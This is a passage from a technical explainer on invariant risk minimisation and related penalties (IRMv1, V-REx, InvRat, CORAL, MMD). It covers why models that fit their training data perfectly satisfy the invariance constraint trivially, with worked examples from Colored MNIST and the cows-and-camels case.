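# Invariant risk minimisation when the training environments are already fitted perfectly

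## What does invariant risk minimisation ask of a predictor?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training a predictor on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, so that it relies only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to address a common failure of machine learning. A model does well on data that resemble its training data but badly once circumstances change, because it has learned a correlation that held only where and when the training data were collected.

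The running example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

When all the photographs are pooled, nothing in them shows that grass is a shortcut for recognising cows. But suppose the pictures come in two batches from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures in the first batch and 90% in the second. The link between cows and grass is strong in both batches, but its strength changes, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) suggests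 Britain and Goa as the two countries, since cows in Goa do turn up on beaches. Researchers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which loses this evidence. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, did so with images from different writers under different conditions.

An *environment*, in the vocabulary of the field, is a data source or condition $e$ with its own probability distribution over inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there,

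$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. *Training risk* is the average of the same loss over the training sample. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training: pool the data from all environments and minimise the average loss. An *invariant feature*, such as the animal's shape, has the same relation to the label in every environment. A *spurious feature*, such as the landscape, predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change or reverse elsewhere. The hope behind IRM is to do well in environments that nobody has sampled yet, and Arjovsky and colleagues measure success by the worst risk over a large set of possible environments, of which the training environments are only a few.

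Invariant risk minimisation can identify a shortcut as unstable only if the training environments differ in how often the shortcut agrees with the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with a toy model in which the two agree with probability $p_e$ in environment $e$. If $p_e$ is the same in every training environment, the data contain no sign that the shortcut is unstable, so no method can detect the instability from them.

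### The invariance constraint

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. The *representation* $\Phi$ maps an input to features, and the *classifier* $w$ maps features to a prediction, so that the whole predictor is $w \circ \Phi$. (The literature says "classifier" even when the task is regression.) A representation *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments if there is a single classifier $w$ that minimises the risk in every one of them at once. IRM then looks for the most accurate predictor that has this property:

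$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The first half is ERM. The second half is the *invariance constraint*. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, write it as a set of inequalities, perhaps the easiest form to remember: in every training environment $e$, $R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)$ for every classifier $\bar w$ in the permitted class. This means that, with the features $\Phi$ held fixed, replacing the shared classifier $w$ with another permitted classifier cannot lower the risk in any training environment.

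The definition says nothing about stable correlations, so it takes a step to see why it captures them. Fix a feature value $h$ and consider what the best prediction is for inputs with $\Phi(X^e) = h$. Under squared loss the best single number is the mean of the labels, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best probability to announce is the true frequency of the label given $h$, which for labels 0 and 1 is the same conditional expectation. With no restriction on the form of $w$, the optimal classifier in each environment is therefore the function that sends $h$ to this expectation. One classifier can be optimal everywhere exactly when

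$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every pair of environments and every $h$ that occurs in both. Where the environments share no feature values, the condition is silent.

To put numbers on the cow example, we can assume that half of all pictures show cows and that, in both countries, one camel in ten stands on grass. If the representation keeps only the landscape, a beige picture shows a cow with probability 0.18 in the first country and 0.10 in the second. The optimal classifiers therefore differ, and the representation fails the test. If it keeps only the animal's shape, the probabilities are the same in both countries. The test depends on using a loss under which correct probabilities matter. If the loss counted only right and wrong answers, "beige means camel" would be the best rule in both countries, and the landscape representation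 would pass.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen developed an earlier version of this idea in causal inference. Their method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a subset of the input variables that predicts the label in the same way in all environments. Under suitable conditions, that subset consists of the label's direct causes. But the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and choosing a subset makes little sense for images, because a cow doesn't occupy the same pixels in every image. IRM instead searches over representations, which a neural network can learn.

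### A worked example with two environments

A small linear model in the 2019 paper shows the constraint at work. There are two inputs, a cause $X_1$ of the label and an effect $X_2$ of it:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The two training environments differ only in the variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ by least squares, and there are three regressions to try. From $X_1$ alone the coefficient is 1. From $X_2$ alone it is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$. From both together the coefficients are $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. With the numbers filled in, and the mean squared errors worked out alongside:

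| Inputs | Coefficients, variance 10 | Coefficients, variance 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficients in both environments. It also has the largest training error of the three, eleven times that of the full regression in the first environment and twenty-one times in the second. ERM minimises error on the pooled training data, so it does not select this regression and instead puts a weight of 15/16 on $X_2$ and 1/16 on $X_1$.

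Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments that change the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ in any way, for instance by setting $X_2$ to a million whatever the label is. In that environment, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while $\hat Y = X_1$ makes the same modest errors as before. Across all the allowed environments, $\hat Y = X_1$ is the only linear predictor whose worst-case risk is finite.

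Other methods of the time also fail on this example. Minimising the risk of the worst training environment is equivalent, under mild conditions, to minimising some weighted average of the training risks, and minimising any such average gives a predictor that relies on $X_2$. Domain adaptation looks for features whose distribution is the same in every environment, which rules out $X_1$ because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and they do not, because the noise in $Y$ also changes. IRM requires less than either of these two methods. The feature distribution and the noise level may change between environments, as long as the best prediction from a given feature value stays the same.

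### From the constraint to a penalty

Training a neural network directly on the constrained problem is impractical because every constraint contains its own optimisation, so each training step would first require finding the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1, in a series of steps.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first turns the constraint into a penalty by adding a term $\lambda \cdot \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ to each environment's risk. Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. When $\lambda = 0$, the objective reduces to ERM.

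The obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, for which least squares has a formula,

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big].$$

This is a bad penalty, as the linear example shows. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the spurious feature gets through, and let the classifier be $w = (1, 0)$, which ignores the second component. At $c = 0$ the representation is correct and the distance is zero. When $c$ is tiny but not zero, the best classifier in the environment still uses $X_2$ and compensates for the small $c$ with a huge coefficient. In the environment with variance 10, the squared distance is $0.83\,(1 + 1/c^2)$: about 83 at $c = 0.1$, 1.7 at $c = 1$ and 0.83 at $c = 10$. So the penalty is very large close to the correct representation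 and shrinks as the representation relies more on the spurious feature. The paper says the penalty goes to zero for large $c$. With these numbers it levels off instead, but it still decreases as $c$ grows, so an optimiser that follows the gradient will move away from the solution.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, and the remedy is to undo it. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations of least squares, so one can measure by how much $w$ violates them:

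$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big] \Big\|^2.$$

In the same example this comes to $100c^2$, a smooth bowl with its lowest point at $c = 0$.

Training could still drive the penalty to zero without changing the predictor. Multiplying the representation by a factor $0 < \gamma < 1$ and the classifier by $1/\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^2$. This is possible because the split into representation and classifier is arbitrary, since any invertible transformation can move from one part into the other. It also means that $w$ can take any non-zero value if $\Phi$ is adjusted to match, so we can prevent the rescaling by fixing $w$ and searching over $\Phi$ alone.

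How simple can the fixed classifier be? As simple as the number 1. For linear predictors Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a coefficient vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some representation if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. By the chain rule, the left-hand side is the derivative of the risk when one multiplies the whole predictor by a scalar $w$ and evaluates at $w = 1$. So the representation can output the prediction itself, and the classifier on top of it can be a dummy that multiplies by 1.0. Written with a gradient, the penalty no longer depends on squared loss, and this gives the final form:

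$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big). \tag{IRMv1}$$

The squared gradient, summed over environments, is the *IRM penalty*. It shows whether scaling all the finished predictor's outputs up or down by a common factor would lower the risk in any environment. For a binary classifier under cross-entropy, scaling the outputs up makes every prediction more confident, so the penalty is zero when the overall level of confidence is already optimal in each environment separately.

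In the linear example one can follow this through by hand. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ the gradient vanishes when

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0.$$

With one environment, a whole ellipse of predictors satisfies this. With two different values of $\sigma^2$, both the bracket and $b^2$ must be zero, which leaves $b = 0$ and either $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The first solution is the *null predictor*, which gives the same output for every input, and the second is the invariant predictor. The risk term favours the invariant predictor, whose summed error is 30, compared with 60 for the null predictor. The number of environments needed in general is harder to determine. For the ERM solution, the gradients are about $+0.59$ in the first environment and $-0.59$ in the second. ERM stops there because these gradients cancel in the pooled data, but they still add to the penalty because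 it squares each one separately.

The invariant predictor achieves a lower IRM objective than the ERM solution only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. The ERM solution has a summed risk of about 1.9 and a penalty of about 0.69, while the invariant predictor has a summed risk of 30 and a penalty of zero.

IRMv1 is also weaker than the original problem. It tests only whether rescaling all outputs by a common factor would improve the predictor, whereas the original constraint compared the classifier with every alternative. Ahuja and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as only "approximately locally optimal" in each environment. Zhao calls the penalty a heuristic relaxation that is sensitive to scaling, parameterisation and optimisation, and describes it as one of many biases in large networks. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that the objective is not convex even in the linear case, so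 the solution can depend on where training starts.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test task for IRM comes from the same paper. Colored MNIST starts from the grey images of handwritten digits and builds a two-class problem in which colour misleads. The recipe is short:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
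3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, except that with probability $p^e$ the colour is the wrong one. In the two training environments $p^e$ is 0.2 and 0.1. In the test environment it is 0.9.

A predictor that uses only the digit can be right 75% of the time in any environment, because of the flipped labels. One that uses only the colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. Colour is therefore the better feature in both training environments, and the only sign that it is unreliable is that its accuracy differs between them.

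Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on this task and reported these accuracies, in per cent, as means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
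| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

These results date from 2019 and come from a synthetic task with small networks, so they are best read as showing that the penalty can work. ERM does far worse than chance at test. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test, where it is a few points below that of a network that never saw any colour. IRM's accuracy still drops by about four points between training and test, so some reliance on colour seems to have survived. "Invariant Risk Minimization" reports the same finding from a plot of how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the environments nearly coincided except at extreme outputs, possibly because there were too few examples there to match them.

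Averaged over the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Colour is more reliable than the digit there, so no rule based on the two can beat 85% on fresh data from those environments. The table shows that ERM scored 87.4% in training. The extra 2.4 points can only come from the network having begun to memorise individual training images whose labels or colours were wrong.

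### Fitting the training data perfectly

Networks much larger than these can memorise the entire training sample, and three terms help describe the result. A predictor has a *perfect fit* when its loss is zero in every training environment. That loss may be zero on the whole population or only on the sample, and the difference matters greatly. A problem is *realizable* when some available predictor has zero risk on the full population, so that the labels carry no noise. *Interpolation* means fitting every example in the training sample, including those with noisy labels.

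The cow pictures are realizable if an animal's shape always determines its label, as it does in the version of the example in Arjovsky's thesis. (The thesis uses "realizable" more broadly, for any problem in which the expected label given the full input is the same in all environments.) Colored MNIST is not realizable, because a quarter of its labels are flipped and no feature of the image predicts the flips. A large enough network can still interpolate its training data.

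IRM requires a shared classifier that no alternative can improve on in any training environment. No alternative can beat a loss of zero, so a network that fits every training environment perfectly meets this requirement whatever features it uses. Among such networks, the constraint therefore can't separate a predictor that recognises cows by their shape from one that relies on the grass and a memorised list of exceptions.

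## Why does a perfect fit satisfy the invariance constraint automatically?

The usual losses are never negative, because squared error is a square and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of a probability, which is at most 1. The risk in an environment therefore cannot fall below zero, which is the only fact used in the proof. Suppose that a predictor $w \circ \Phi$ has zero risk in every training environment.

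1. Take any other classifier $\bar w$ on the same features. In every environment $R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ge 0 = R^e(w \circ \Phi)$.
2. No alternative therefore improves on $w$ in any environment, so $w$ is optimal in all of them at once and the invariance constraint holds.
3. The IRM objective is the sum of the risks. It equals zero here, its lowest possible value, so $w \circ \Phi$ is a solution of IRM.

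Conversely, if a perfect fit is available, every solution of IRM is a perfect fit. The minimum of the IRM objective is then zero, and a sum of non-negative risks is zero only when each of them is zero. So the solutions of IRM are exactly the perfect fits. ERM minimises the same sum without the constraint, so by the same reasoning it has the same solutions. This is true of risks on the whole population and of risks on the training sample, as long as one uses the same kind throughout.

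We can watch this happen with the cows and camels. Suppose each country supplies 100 pictures of cows and 100 of camels, in the proportions used before. A representation that keeps only the landscape fails the test, because 18% of beige pictures show cows in the first country and 10% in the second. Now let the network memorise the 50 training pictures in which the landscape misleads, by adding a mark to their features:

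| Feature value | Pictures, first country | Pictures, second country | Share of cows in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, no mark | 80 | 90 | 100% |
| Green, marked | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Beige, no mark | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| Beige, marked | 20 | 10 | 100% |

The label now has the same relation to the features in both countries, and one classifier fits both samples without error. The mistake rates had differed, at 18% and 10%, and memorising the mistakes removed that difference. A new picture of a cow on a beach has no mark, so the network will label it a camel.

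### Proposition 1 and its limits

Lin, Dong and colleagues, in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), stated the result formally for models that memorise their training data. Their risk is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, summed over the training examples. They assume that the numbers of training environments and examples are finite, and that the model has enough capacity for some setting of its parameters to have zero risk in every training environment. They call the set of all such settings the overfitting region, $\Omega$. They show that IRM reduces to ERM in $\Omega$ and that every member of $\Omega$ is a solution of IRM (Proposition 1). If the risk is also differentiable in the parameters, every member of $\Omega$ also minimises the IRMv1 objective (Corollary 1).

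The proof of the proposition follows the steps above. For the corollary, Lin and colleagues also prove by contradiction that the gradient is zero at a perfect fit. If the gradient were not zero, a small step against it would lower the risk. But the risk is already zero and cannot be negative. Both terms of IRMv1 are therefore zero, whatever the penalty weight $\lambda$.

The algebra does not require a finite sample, but finiteness makes the capacity assumption plausible, because a large network can fit a finite sample perfectly even when its labels are noisy. Proposition 1 concerns the constraint itself, so neither a better optimiser nor a closer approximation than IRMv1 would avoid the problem.

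The proposition does not imply that a network with a perfect fit relies on spurious features. If the invariant predictor also fits the sample, it belongs to $\Omega$ too, and the proposition does not determine which member of $\Omega$ a training run will reach. Lin and colleagues claim only that a model in $\Omega$ "may behave arbitrarily badly" in a new environment. They use experiments to examine how far real networks rely on colour.

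Proposition 1 also has no bearing on models that cannot fit their training data. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built text classifiers by freezing DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, and training only a linear layer on its 768 features. Their three datasets had between 70,000 and 101,000 training texts. A layer of that size has far too few weights to memorise so many labels, especially in the set-ups where the experimenters had flipped a fifth of them. They planted shortcuts in the texts in three ways and reversed them at test. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data resembling the training set. These results are compatible with Proposition 1, because the training risk stayed well above zero and the penalty could therefore still act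 on the classifiers' training errors.

### The IRMv1 penalty as the fit improves

How does the penalty behave on the way to a perfect fit? Under squared loss, multiplying a predictor $f$ by a scalar $w$ gives the risk $\mathbb{E}[(wf - y)^2]$, and the gradient at $w = 1$ is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)\,f\big].$$

Each example contributes its error times its prediction to the gradient, so when all the errors are zero, the gradient is zero regardless of which features $f$ uses.

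*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves a version of this result for fits that are good but not perfect. If the training risks sum to at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change as $w$ varies. The bound follows from a quantitative form of the contradiction above. If the gradient is $g$, moving $w$ by $g/L$ against the gradient lowers the risk by at least $g^2/(2L)$, but the risk can't fall by more than $\delta$ because it starts at or below $\delta$ and can't be negative. Under squared loss, $L = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. For labels of $\pm 1$ and predictions close to them, $L$ is about 2, so a total risk of 0.01 limits the penalty to about 0.04 in each environment.

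Yoshida and Slavakis conclude that a representation built on spurious features can pass as invariant if it achieves a low training loss, which is most likely when the training environments resemble one another. The conclusion is sound when a small penalty is taken as a sign of invariance, but it is weaker as a claim about training, because $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 in their experiments, so a penalty of 0.04 would add 400 to the objective. Models that fit well can therefore still differ greatly in their IRMv1 objective, and the differences disappear completely only at zero risk.

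For classification it helps to code the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$ and to define the *margin* of an example as its label times the network's output. The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ at margin $m$. Multiplying the output by $w$ turns this into $\log(1 + e^{-wm})$, whose derivative at $w = 1$ is $-m\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. If every example in an environment has the same margin $m$, the penalty for that environment is

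$$\big(m\,\sigma(-m)\big)^2.$$

| Margin $m$ | Loss | IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 |

The penalty is zero for the null predictor, which gives both labels a probability of one half. It peaks at about 0.078 near a margin of 1.28, then falls towards zero as the margin grows. Every predictor below the table's first row classifies all its examples correctly, so the penalty in these rows measures only underconfidence. A network that recognises shapes and one that relies on landscape and memory receive the same penalty if they have the same margins.

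A large $\lambda$ raises the hump in the middle of the objective without changing either end. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, a predictor of this kind needs a margin of about 6.7 before its objective drops below that of the null predictor. A large network can reach that margin. Lin and colleagues switched the penalty on only after 200 of 1,500 training steps in their Colored MNIST runs, so the network had some time to move away from the null predictor first.

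### Logistic loss never reaches zero

The loss in the last row of the table is small but not zero. The logistic loss is positive at every finite margin, so no network with finite outputs strictly belongs to $\Omega$ under this loss. This is a gap between Proposition 1 and practice, since Lin and colleagues themselves use cross-entropy.

A training sample is *separable* if some available predictor classifies every example in it correctly. Doubling such a predictor's outputs doubles all the margins and lowers the loss, and repeated doubling brings the loss ever closer to zero but never to zero itself. If the classifier may rescale its input freely, then no finite classifier is optimal on top of these features in any environment, so no correct predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. The conclusion of Proposition 1 therefore holds only in the limit. As the outputs grow, the loss and the penalty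 both tend to zero, for spurious and invariant features alike.

Studying the limit gives more information than the proposition does, because predictors approach zero loss at different speeds. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) does this for linear classifiers on separable data. It adds a term to IRMv1 that penalises large weights and studies the solution as that term's coefficient shrinks to zero. The weights then grow without bound, while the loss and the IRM penalty go to zero. Any direction the weights converge to is a maximum-margin classifier, meaning its smallest margin on the pooled training sample is as large as possible for weights of a given length.

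The table shows why. Suppose that, with weights of equal length, a classifier based on shape has a margin of 5 on every picture and one based mostly on grass has a margin of 10. The grass classifier has a lower loss and a penalty more than 5,000 times smaller, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective. Earlier work, whose technique Wald and colleagues adapted, had shown that ordinary training with such losses selects the maximum-margin classifier in the same limit. So on separable data, the penalty does not steer a linear model away from the ERM solution.

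The proof covers linear models and the exact minimiser of the objective. It does not establish where gradient descent ends up, because the IRMv1 objective is not convex and the standard techniques for analysing gradient descent do not apply. But in simulations, Wald and colleagues found that IRMv1 without a penalty on the weights came very close to the maximum-margin solution.

### V-REx and InvRat

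Other methods replace the gradient with a different measure of invariance. Krueger and colleagues proposed *risk extrapolation*. The risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted combination of the training risks is the risk on a mixture of the training environments. If some of the weights are negative, the combination stands for an environment more extreme than any in the training set. Minimising the worst such combination pushes the training risks towards equality. A simpler variant, *V-REx*, penalises their variance directly:

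$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\big].$$

Requiring equal risks across environments is different from requiring a shared optimal classifier. In the linear example with noise variances of 10 and 20, the invariant predictor has risks of 10 and 20, whose variance is 25. The ERM solution has risks of about 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of about 0.0004. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for the ERM solution than for the invariant predictor at any $\lambda$. V-REx suits problems in which the labels are equally noisy in every environment.

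*Invariant rationalisation*, or InvRat, stays closer to the original constraint. Alongside the shared classifier $w$, it trains a separate classifier $w_e$ for each environment on the same representation. The penalty is the amount by which the separate classifiers do better:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \ \max_{\{w_e\}} \ \sum_e \Big( R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\,\big[R^e(w \circ \Phi) - R^e(w_e \circ \Phi)\big] \Big).$$

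If the landscape predicts different labels in two countries, each country's own classifier will beat the shared one, and the difference in brackets is positive. The difference is zero exactly when the shared classifier is optimal in that environment.

In their supplement, Lin and colleagues prove that V-REx and InvRat fail in the same way as IRMv1 when the loss is zero. For V-REx, the risks are all zero, so their variance is zero. For InvRat, a separate classifier cannot improve on a shared one that already has zero risk, so the difference between their risks is zero. In both cases the whole objective is zero, and every member of $\Omega$ minimises it.

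If the fit is nearly perfect, with no training risk above $\varepsilon$, the variance of the risks, which V-REx penalises, is at most $\varepsilon^2$. InvRat penalises the gap between the shared classifier's risk and that of a separate classifier for each environment. This gap is at most $\varepsilon$, since it can't exceed the shared classifier's risk.

| Method | Penalty | At zero risk everywhere | If every risk is at most $\varepsilon$ |
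|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | Squared gradient in each environment | 0 | At most $2L\varepsilon$ per environment |
| V-REx | Variance of the risks | 0 | At most $\varepsilon^2$ |
| InvRat | Gain from a separate classifier in each environment | 0 | At most $\varepsilon$ per environment |

The bound for V-REx is the tightest when the risks are small. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the variance of the risks is at most 0.0001, so even with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ the penalty adds at most 1 to the objective.

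### Penalties on feature distributions

All three penalties depend on the features only through the loss. Other methods compare the features themselves, so their penalties need not shrink when the loss does. CORAL penalises differences in feature covariances between environments, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) penalises a more general distance between the feature distributions.

The memorised cow pictures show the difference. In the first country, 40% of the pictures are green without a mark and 10% are beige with a mark, while in the second these shares are 45% and 5%. The feature distributions differ even though the training loss is zero, so a penalty on the difference stays positive. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape has half cows and half camels in both countries, so its penalty is zero. Matching the features therefore separates the two predictors here, but matching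 their final answers would not, because both predictors answer "cow" for half the pictures in each country.

The drawback of matching feature distributions is that they can differ between environments for good reasons. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a two-class problem in which half the labels are 1 in one environment and nine tenths are 1 in another, with no other difference. A perfect predictor for the first environment predicts 1 half the time. If matching forces it to do the same in the second, at most 60% of its predictions there can be right. (The paper gives a maximum of 20%, but half the examples can be correct 1s and another tenth correct 0s.) Matching the features separately within each class avoids this failure but not all others. It still fails if the labels are noisy and the mix of inputs changes between environments while the rule from input to label stays fixed.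 In that case, class-by-class matching will almost always rule out even the representation that keeps the whole input, which IRM allows.

Training with a penalty that stays positive at zero loss may also fail to find the invariant predictor. Wald and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on simulated data from two environments, with 800 and 100 training examples. The spurious feature carried information about the label only in the first environment. With few input dimensions, the invariance methods, including CORAL and MMD, did clearly better than ERM in the worst environment. With more dimensions, all of these methods reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage over ERM shrank. IRMv1 became practically identical to ERM. CORAL and MMD did not converge to the maximum-margin classifier, but they still separated the training data with a clear margin, and their accuracy in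 the worst environment also fell.

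## Which imperfect predictors also pass without being invariant?

A predictor can have a zero or near-zero IRM penalty even when its training loss is well above zero. The simplest example is the null predictor, which ignores its input. Other predictors use a spurious feature in a way that the IRM penalty cannot detect, or use it only on inputs unlike the training data. Depending on the case, the problem lies in the invariance constraint, in IRMv1 as an approximation to it, or in the optimiser.

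### The null predictor

The null predictor has zero IRM penalty because rescaling an output of zero changes nothing.

Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper, which justifies the scalar classifier, characterises the linear predictors that pass, including the null predictor. Its condition, $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment, means that each risk gradient is perpendicular to the coefficients $v$. A representation can then discard the directions of these gradients and still keep $v$, so no classifier on top of it can improve the predictor.

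Under squared loss, each of these conditions is a quadratic equation whose solutions form an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients. The point $v = 0$ solves all the equations, so every ellipsoid passes through it. The predictors that pass in all environments lie where the ellipsoids intersect. Arjovsky and colleagues draw an example in which the intersection has several disconnected pieces, one of which contains $v = 0$. A training run has to violate the constraint to get from one piece to another, and a large $\lambda$ penalises that heavily.

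The best constant prediction is the mean label, so the null predictor also meets the original constraint, which allows any classifier, when that mean is zero. This happens when the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ in equal numbers. If the mean is not zero, the null predictor passes only the scalar test. Arjovsky and colleagues noted this case and replied that the ERM term would discard the null predictor. That is correct for the minimum of the objective. On Colored MNIST, the null predictor and the best invariant predictor both have zero penalty, but the null predictor has a cross-entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, compared with about 0.56 for the best invariant predictor.

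Gradient descent often reaches the null predictor anyway. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) trained networks with IRMv1 and a penalty weight of 10,000 on three classification tasks. Two were the original Colored MNIST and a variant with 10% label noise. The third used images of two overlaid waves, where the coarse wave's orientation is the invariant feature and the fine wave's is spurious. Training and test loss ended at 0.69 on all three tasks. Huh and Baidya often saw the same collapse when they switched the penalty on only late in training.

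A short calculation shows how the trap works. Let $g$ be a rule with outputs $\pm 1$, let $c = \mathbb{E}[Yg]$ measure how well it predicts the label, and suppose that the network outputs $sg$ for some small $s$. To leading order, the logistic risk plus the weighted penalty in one environment is

$$\log 2 - \frac{sc}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{s^2c^2}{4}.$$

The risk falls in proportion to $s$, but the penalty grows with $s^2$ and is multiplied by $\lambda$. Their sum is lowest at $sc = 1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the risk at that point is only 0.00005 below that of a coin flip. The depth of this minimum does not depend on $c$, so a rule based on colour does about as well as one based on the digit.

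This would explain why the networks on Colored MNIST had the same loss as always predicting 50%, but averaged 73% accuracy in training and 23% at test, with large differences between runs. Their outputs were probably almost zero but often still had signs that followed the colour.

Huh and Baidya avoided the collapse with the *augmented Lagrangian method*, a standard technique for constrained optimisation. It gives each environment's constraint a multiplier of its own, which accumulates the violations as training proceeds. The fixed penalty weight can then be much smaller, between 1 and 10 in their runs. Their results on the two Colored MNIST tasks were as follows, with the training value before the slash and the test value after it:

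| Method | Original: loss | Original: accuracy (%) | Variant: loss | Variant: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.36 / 1.44 | 85 / 10 | 0.13 / 0.73 | 94 / 80 |
| IRMv1, large fixed penalty | 0.69 / 0.69 | 73 / 23 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 60 / 52 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 / 0.69 | 64 / 66 | 0.17 / 0.47 | 93 / 91 |
| ERM with uninformative colours | 0.57 / 0.58 | 74 / 74 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 94 / 94 |

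Changing the method raised IRMv1's test accuracy on the original task from 23% to 66%, so the optimiser had largely caused the collapse. But the test loss on that task stayed at 0.69, and on the variant it was almost three times the training loss. The networks' confidence was still wrong in the test environment, even when their predictions were correct.

### A counterexample with two bits

Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictor could do well on both the ERM term and the penalty. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found one in a simplified Colored MNIST that replaces the images with two binary inputs. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first input, $X_1$, stands for the digit and disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment. The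 second input, $X_2$, stands for the colour and disagrees with the label with probability $\beta_e$, which changes between environments. In their example, the two training environments have $(\alpha, \beta_e)$ equal to $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$, and the loss is half the squared error.

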